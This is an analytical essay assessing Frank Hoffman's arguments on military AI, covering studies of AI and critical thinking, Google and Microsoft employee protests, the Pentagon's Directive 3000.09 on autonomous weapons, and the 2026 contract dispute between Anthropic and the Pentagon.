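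By December 2026, general-purpose AI models worked as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The change in software came sooner than he expected, though he had also warned against complacency. Building a robot that can find its way through an unfamiliar battle on its own is harder, and his estimate for that could still turn out to be about right.

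The error matters for cyber d'oeil because Hoffman assumed armies would have time to learn how to educate officers for it. The officers who will use these systems are now students, and many already do their coursework with AI.

### Officers who think less

Hoffman's main fear in *AI and Critical Thinking* is that new officers will be less able to question what an AI system tells them. He expects more such officers to arrive from university over the next decade. He thinks AI could produce "flabby thinking", though he does not think it will rewire their brains. He cites two studies and admits that one is limited and inconclusive.

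In the first, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly, and collected 936 examples of tasks. Participants said they had thought critically in about 59% of them. In most cases they also said that AI reduced the effort of activities such as analysing a problem or evaluating an answer. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

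Hoffman writes that this research suggests AI use results in "diminished critical reflection". Lee and colleagues are more careful, and write of the *risks* of diminished critical reflection. They measured what people said about their own thinking, not how well they thought, and they state that their analysis does not establish causation. Some participants also confused less effort with less critical thinking. The survey also found a shift in the kind of thinking, from doing a task to checking and steering the AI's work, which is similar to what a general does with a staff.

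In the second study, from MIT, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*) recorded the brain activity of 54 people in three groups as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and struggled to quote from their own essays. In a fourth session, 18 participants returned and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity when they wrote without it.

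The evidence for this is thin, though it sounds alarming. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants for adequate statistical power. They also point out that fewer significant connections in one group do not necessarily mean weaker brain activity, and that the search-engine group could quote its essays about as well as the group with no tools. On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, the MIT researchers call the study preliminary and say that the results may not apply to other tasks. An essay written with ChatGPT is also only partly the writer's own work, so it is not surprising that the writer remembers it less well.

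Neither study tested officers or followed anyone for years, so they cannot show that AI will produce worse commanders. A better reason for Hoffman's fear is Lisanne Bainbridge's old argument about automation, which Lee and colleagues cite in the introduction to the Microsoft survey. She argued that if machines do the routine work and leave only the exceptions to people, people lose the practice that would prepare them for the exceptions.

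This is awkward for Hoffman, who in 2017 counted relief from "menial tasks" among the benefits of AI because he thought it would free commanders for creative work. A young officer who has never had to calculate a brigade's fuel needs may not notice when a plan ignores them, which is roughly the mistake Donovan made in the wargame. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they consult AI, and that they stop using it whenever they no longer understand the plan. Following both rules would take up some of the time that AI saves.

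## The policy argument: technology workers who refuse military projects

Armies that rely on AI need the people who write it, and some of those people refuse military work. Hoffman attacked them in a March 2019 essay. He had begun to form the argument ten months earlier, in his review of Paul Scharre's *Army of None*.

### The cost of restraint

Scharre, a former Army Ranger who also worked on policy at the Pentagon, thinks machines that can kill on their own are within technical reach. He would rather set norms for human judgment than ban such machines. Hoffman recommended Scharre's book, then asked, without answering, whether people should build machines that make moral decisions even if they can. He wondered whether anyone could draw a line and where it would go, perhaps between attack and defence, or between destroying a drone and shooting down a crewed aircraft.

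He also complained that Scharre had studied the ethical dangers of autonomous weapons more rigorously than the opportunities. A country that holds back might lose its lead to a state with "no qualms with winning at any cost". The complaint is fair, since anyone who argues for restraint should explain what a country could lose by it.

Hoffman's clearest example of the harm is a ship or air-defence battery under a swarming attack. He had this kind of case in mind when he asked at West Point whether a man on the loop could prove fatal. In such a case he accepted that the machine must shoot. He had no answer of his own to the larger moral question, and in 2019 he relied on Pentagon policy for one.

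### The essay and the people it attacks

By "techno-moralists" Hoffman means technology workers who oppose their employers' military contracts. He had two groups in mind. Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret drone video, and Microsoft employees had objected to supplying the US military with weapons technology. His case against them comes down to four claims:

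- China and Russia will build AI weapons whatever American engineers do.
- If the Pentagon has to do without AI, wars will last longer and more people will suffer.
- Workers who refuse the Pentagon while their companies do business with China are hypocrites.
- Pentagon policy already restrains autonomous weapons, so engineers have less to fear than they think.

In the same essay, Hoffman warned against a "headlong rush" to hand decisions to autonomous systems without considering law and ethics.

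Hoffman wrongly dates the Google letter to 2017. It became public in April 2018, when The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures. The total later passed 4,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). His estimate that five percent of the workforce signed is about right, because Google's parent company had roughly 80,000 employees at the start of 2018.

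He also cites Pew polls as showing that the public trusts the military over business leaders "to do the right thing with AI", by 80 to 45 percent. But Pew asked about general confidence, not AI. MediaPost reported that the 45 percent were Americans with confidence in business leaders to work in the public's best interests. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans trust the military and scientists*, based on an earlier survey, reports that 79 percent had similar confidence in the military. Someone can trust generals to defend the country without having an opinion on how they should use AI.

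Hoffman quotes the objectors but spends little time on their reasons. The Google employees wrote that helping the government with military surveillance "and potentially lethal outcomes" was unacceptable, according to Common Dreams (2018). They thought Google's history and its direct reach into the lives of billions of users made it different from a defence contractor such as Raytheon. The Microsoft employees wrote that they had not signed up to develop weapons and wanted a say in how the company used their work. Asaro, writing on behalf of scholars who supported the Google employees, asked whether a global company should "bolster one country's military dominance".

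Hoffman points to a similar phrase in the Microsoft letter, "one country's government", and reminds the signers that this is the country where Microsoft was founded. But a company with customers all over the world has some reason to care what those customers think of its military work.

The objectors' demand that their employers change policy is harder to defend than their personal refusal. An engineer who does not want to work on targeting can ask for another project or resign, as more than a dozen Google employees did over Maven. In the Google letter, employees asked the company to promise never to build "warfare technology", which would also bind colleagues who wanted to build it. Hoffman quotes a good reply from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said the company would not withhold technology from institutions "that we have elected in democracies".

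### Rivals and the price of refusal

Hoffman had reasonable evidence that China and Russia wanted military AI. Russia had already used robotic ground vehicles in combat. Its Uran robotic tank reportedly performed badly, but he worried more about what the Russians were learning from it. China was developing armed autonomous boats and recruiting some of its best young students. Its military theorists hoped to gain a cognitive advantage over an enemy first, and expected this to lead to superiority in the air, on land and at sea.

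Hoffman did not expect China to lead in the long term. He thought central direction, state-owned enterprises and reliance on Western intellectual property would hold it back, but that it would still become an innovator and "not merely an imitator". His prediction about innovation looks right so far. *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (Delaporte, 2026) cites industry reports that Chinese models' share of global AI use rose from about 1% at the end of 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, although this is weak evidence about Chinese weapons.

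History also gives some support to his view that rivals will not hold back. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* recounts that Britain tried to get submarine warfare banned after the First World War. When that failed, Britain and the United States backed an agreement requiring warships, including submarines, to ensure the safety of a merchant crew before sinking its ship. Germany and the United States still waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War.

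Still, a rival's decision to build a weapon does not settle whether Americans should build the same one. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* argues that a state fails its citizens morally if it leaves them vulnerable, but that it may not risk harm simply because its adversaries do. The best answer to a drone swarm may be a better defence against drones. Hoffman's confidence in the American system also weakens his alarm a little. He thinks the West will stay ahead because its people are free to take risks for rewards, and people with that freedom will sometimes turn work down.

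His claim about longer wars is plausible for any particular war. He argues that without AI the United States would fight at a disadvantage, perhaps in Syria or elsewhere in the Middle East, and would need more troops and crewed weapons to compensate. But a few months earlier he had predicted that robots would make minor wars more likely, and the 2019 essay omits this. If AI halved the number of civilians killed in each strike but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50 percent.

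The strength of Hoffman's argument also depends on whether a refusal deprives the Pentagon of anything. Google withdrew from Maven, but the program continued, and NATO has since adopted the Maven Smart System, which Delaporte describes as a way to combine data from many sensors and speed up targeting. If another company can take over the work, one company's refusal does little harm to soldiers and prevents little killing. Hoffman's argument is much stronger against a refusal by the whole industry.

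That has become less likely. In February 2025 Google removed the promise not to build weapons from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who announced the change, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development at a time of global competition. Hoffman had made a similar argument six years earlier.

### China and the charge of hypocrisy

The accusation in the essay's title is the weakest part of the essay. Hoffman warned that the AI community could expect a backlash if it knowingly helped China's armed forces for money while refusing to help the Pentagon. He named no workers who had done this, and noted only that Google's code of ethics allowed the company to work with governments and armed forces on things other than weapons, "including for China".

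Google's employees had also protested about China. In August 2018 as many as 1,400 of them signed a letter about Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. Fortune (2018) reports that they complained of lacking the information to make ethical decisions about their work. In November a group of Google employees (2018) publicly called on the company to cancel the project. They wrote that their opposition was "not about China" and that they "object to technologies that aid the powerful in oppressing the vulnerable". More than 240 people signed, according to The Intercept. They listed both Maven and Dragonfly among their disappointments with Google, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo.

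All this happened before Hoffman's essay appeared. The totals do not show how many people signed both the Maven and the Dragonfly letters, so some may have been inconsistent. But the charge of refusing the Pentagon while seeking business in China fits Google's management much better than its protesting staff.

Hoffman also uses "hypocrisy" to mean something closer to free-riding. He writes that the objectors force members of the armed forces to take on more risk, which suggests that the objectors enjoy protection while others face the danger. This complaint is more serious, but it applies to almost any civilian who turns down a job in the arms industry. Refusing is also hypocritical only if the objectors believe the technology would make people safer, and many evidently do not.

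### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Hoffman tries to reassure engineers by pointing to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. He writes that it "requires a human to decide when to use lethal force", but the directive contains no such general rule. His next sentence quotes the actual requirement, which is that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. A captain who switches on a defensive system and sets its limits can arguably meet that standard without approving individual shots.

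How much scrutiny a weapon gets under the 2012 directive depends on its intended use:

| Intended use | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Attacking only targets that a human operator has selected | Ordinary procurement process |
| Defending a crewed base or vehicle, under human supervision, against sudden or mass attacks, without selecting people as targets | Ordinary procurement process |
| Using non-lethal means, such as some electronic attacks, against equipment | Ordinary procurement process |
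| Any other use of an autonomous weapon, such as searching for enemy soldiers and killing them | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before fielding |

The Pentagon's directive covered the case of a ship under missile attack six years before Hoffman raised it at West Point. The crew must supervise the system but need not approve each interception. If the directive required a human decision every time, it would be the fatal rule Hoffman was worried about.

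He makes two further mistakes about the policy. He lists an exception for autonomous systems that target other autonomous systems, but the directive contains no such exception. His other exception, for cyber weapons, is correct. He also thinks the policy should preclude the assassination drones in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 advocacy video. Under the directive, senior officials would review such drones and could approve them if they thought the weapon lawful. The murders in the video would be illegal under other laws.

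Many people share his misunderstanding. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel working on drone defence who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise each engagement, and calls him "simply wrong".

Hoffman's broader claim, that the policy is a real restraint, is more defensible. Three senior officials have to approve a weapon twice, which should discourage reckless projects. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in an urgent case. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. As the outlet pointed out, this could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or that every such weapon had received a waiver. In either case, the reviewers had never had to decide whether to reject one.

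The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the old directive but kept the phrase about appropriate human judgment, and its glossary does not define "appropriate". It added the department's ethical principles for AI, including the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from the senior review. One Department of Defense official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it kept the old ambiguities, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that it does not apply to the CIA. The revision therefore gave the engineers Hoffman discussed little new reassurance, but it kept the restraint he had pointed to.

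Since then, the Pentagon has put more emphasis on speed. In January, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by two scholars at Hoffman's former university, warned that competitive pressure can reduce an institution's tolerance for careful evaluation (Annett and Giordano, 2026). In June a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

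None of this proves that the United States has begun the headlong rush Hoffman warned against. Many drones have human pilots, and an army can buy them quickly without handing any decisions to machines. But in 2019 he told engineers that American policy was "properly oriented on precluding that rush", and they would need new evidence to believe that now.

### When a company sets the limits

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the same argument in a form the 2019 essay did not cover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It accepted national security work but prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion.

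In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on separate legal grounds. A San Francisco judge found one designation unlawful in August, as reported in Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

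Hoffman's essay contrasted a small group of objecting workers with executives who understood the nation's needs. At Anthropic, it was the chief executive who refused. Unlike the Google objectors, the company was also willing to work for the military, so the label "techno-moralist" does not fit it well.

The dispute also shows why engineers might want more than the assurance Hoffman offered. If Pentagon policy required a human to decide on every use of lethal force, a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have restricted the department very little. Perhaps the Pentagon wanted to keep an option that Directive 3000.09 leaves open, or perhaps it objected in principle to a supplier having a veto. The phrase "any lawful use" is consistent with both explanations. It also gives less protection than it may seem to, because a weapon could fall outside the directive and still be lawful. The directive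 is the department's own policy, which it can revise and sometimes waive.

Nadella made a good argument for the Pentagon's side, which is that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not the head of an AI company. But a supplier that states its limits in a contract is not overruling the government, which can buy from somebody else. Switching suppliers is easier if Delaporte is right that AI models are largely interchangeable within military systems.

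The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government may use their technology, though agencies can grant waivers for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that observers largely see this as a response to the Anthropic case. In 2019 Hoffman feared that engineers would deny soldiers useful AI, but the government can now do so too, by dropping a supplier over its limits. If going without AI leads to soldiers' deaths, as he argued, the government's policy could also cause such deaths.
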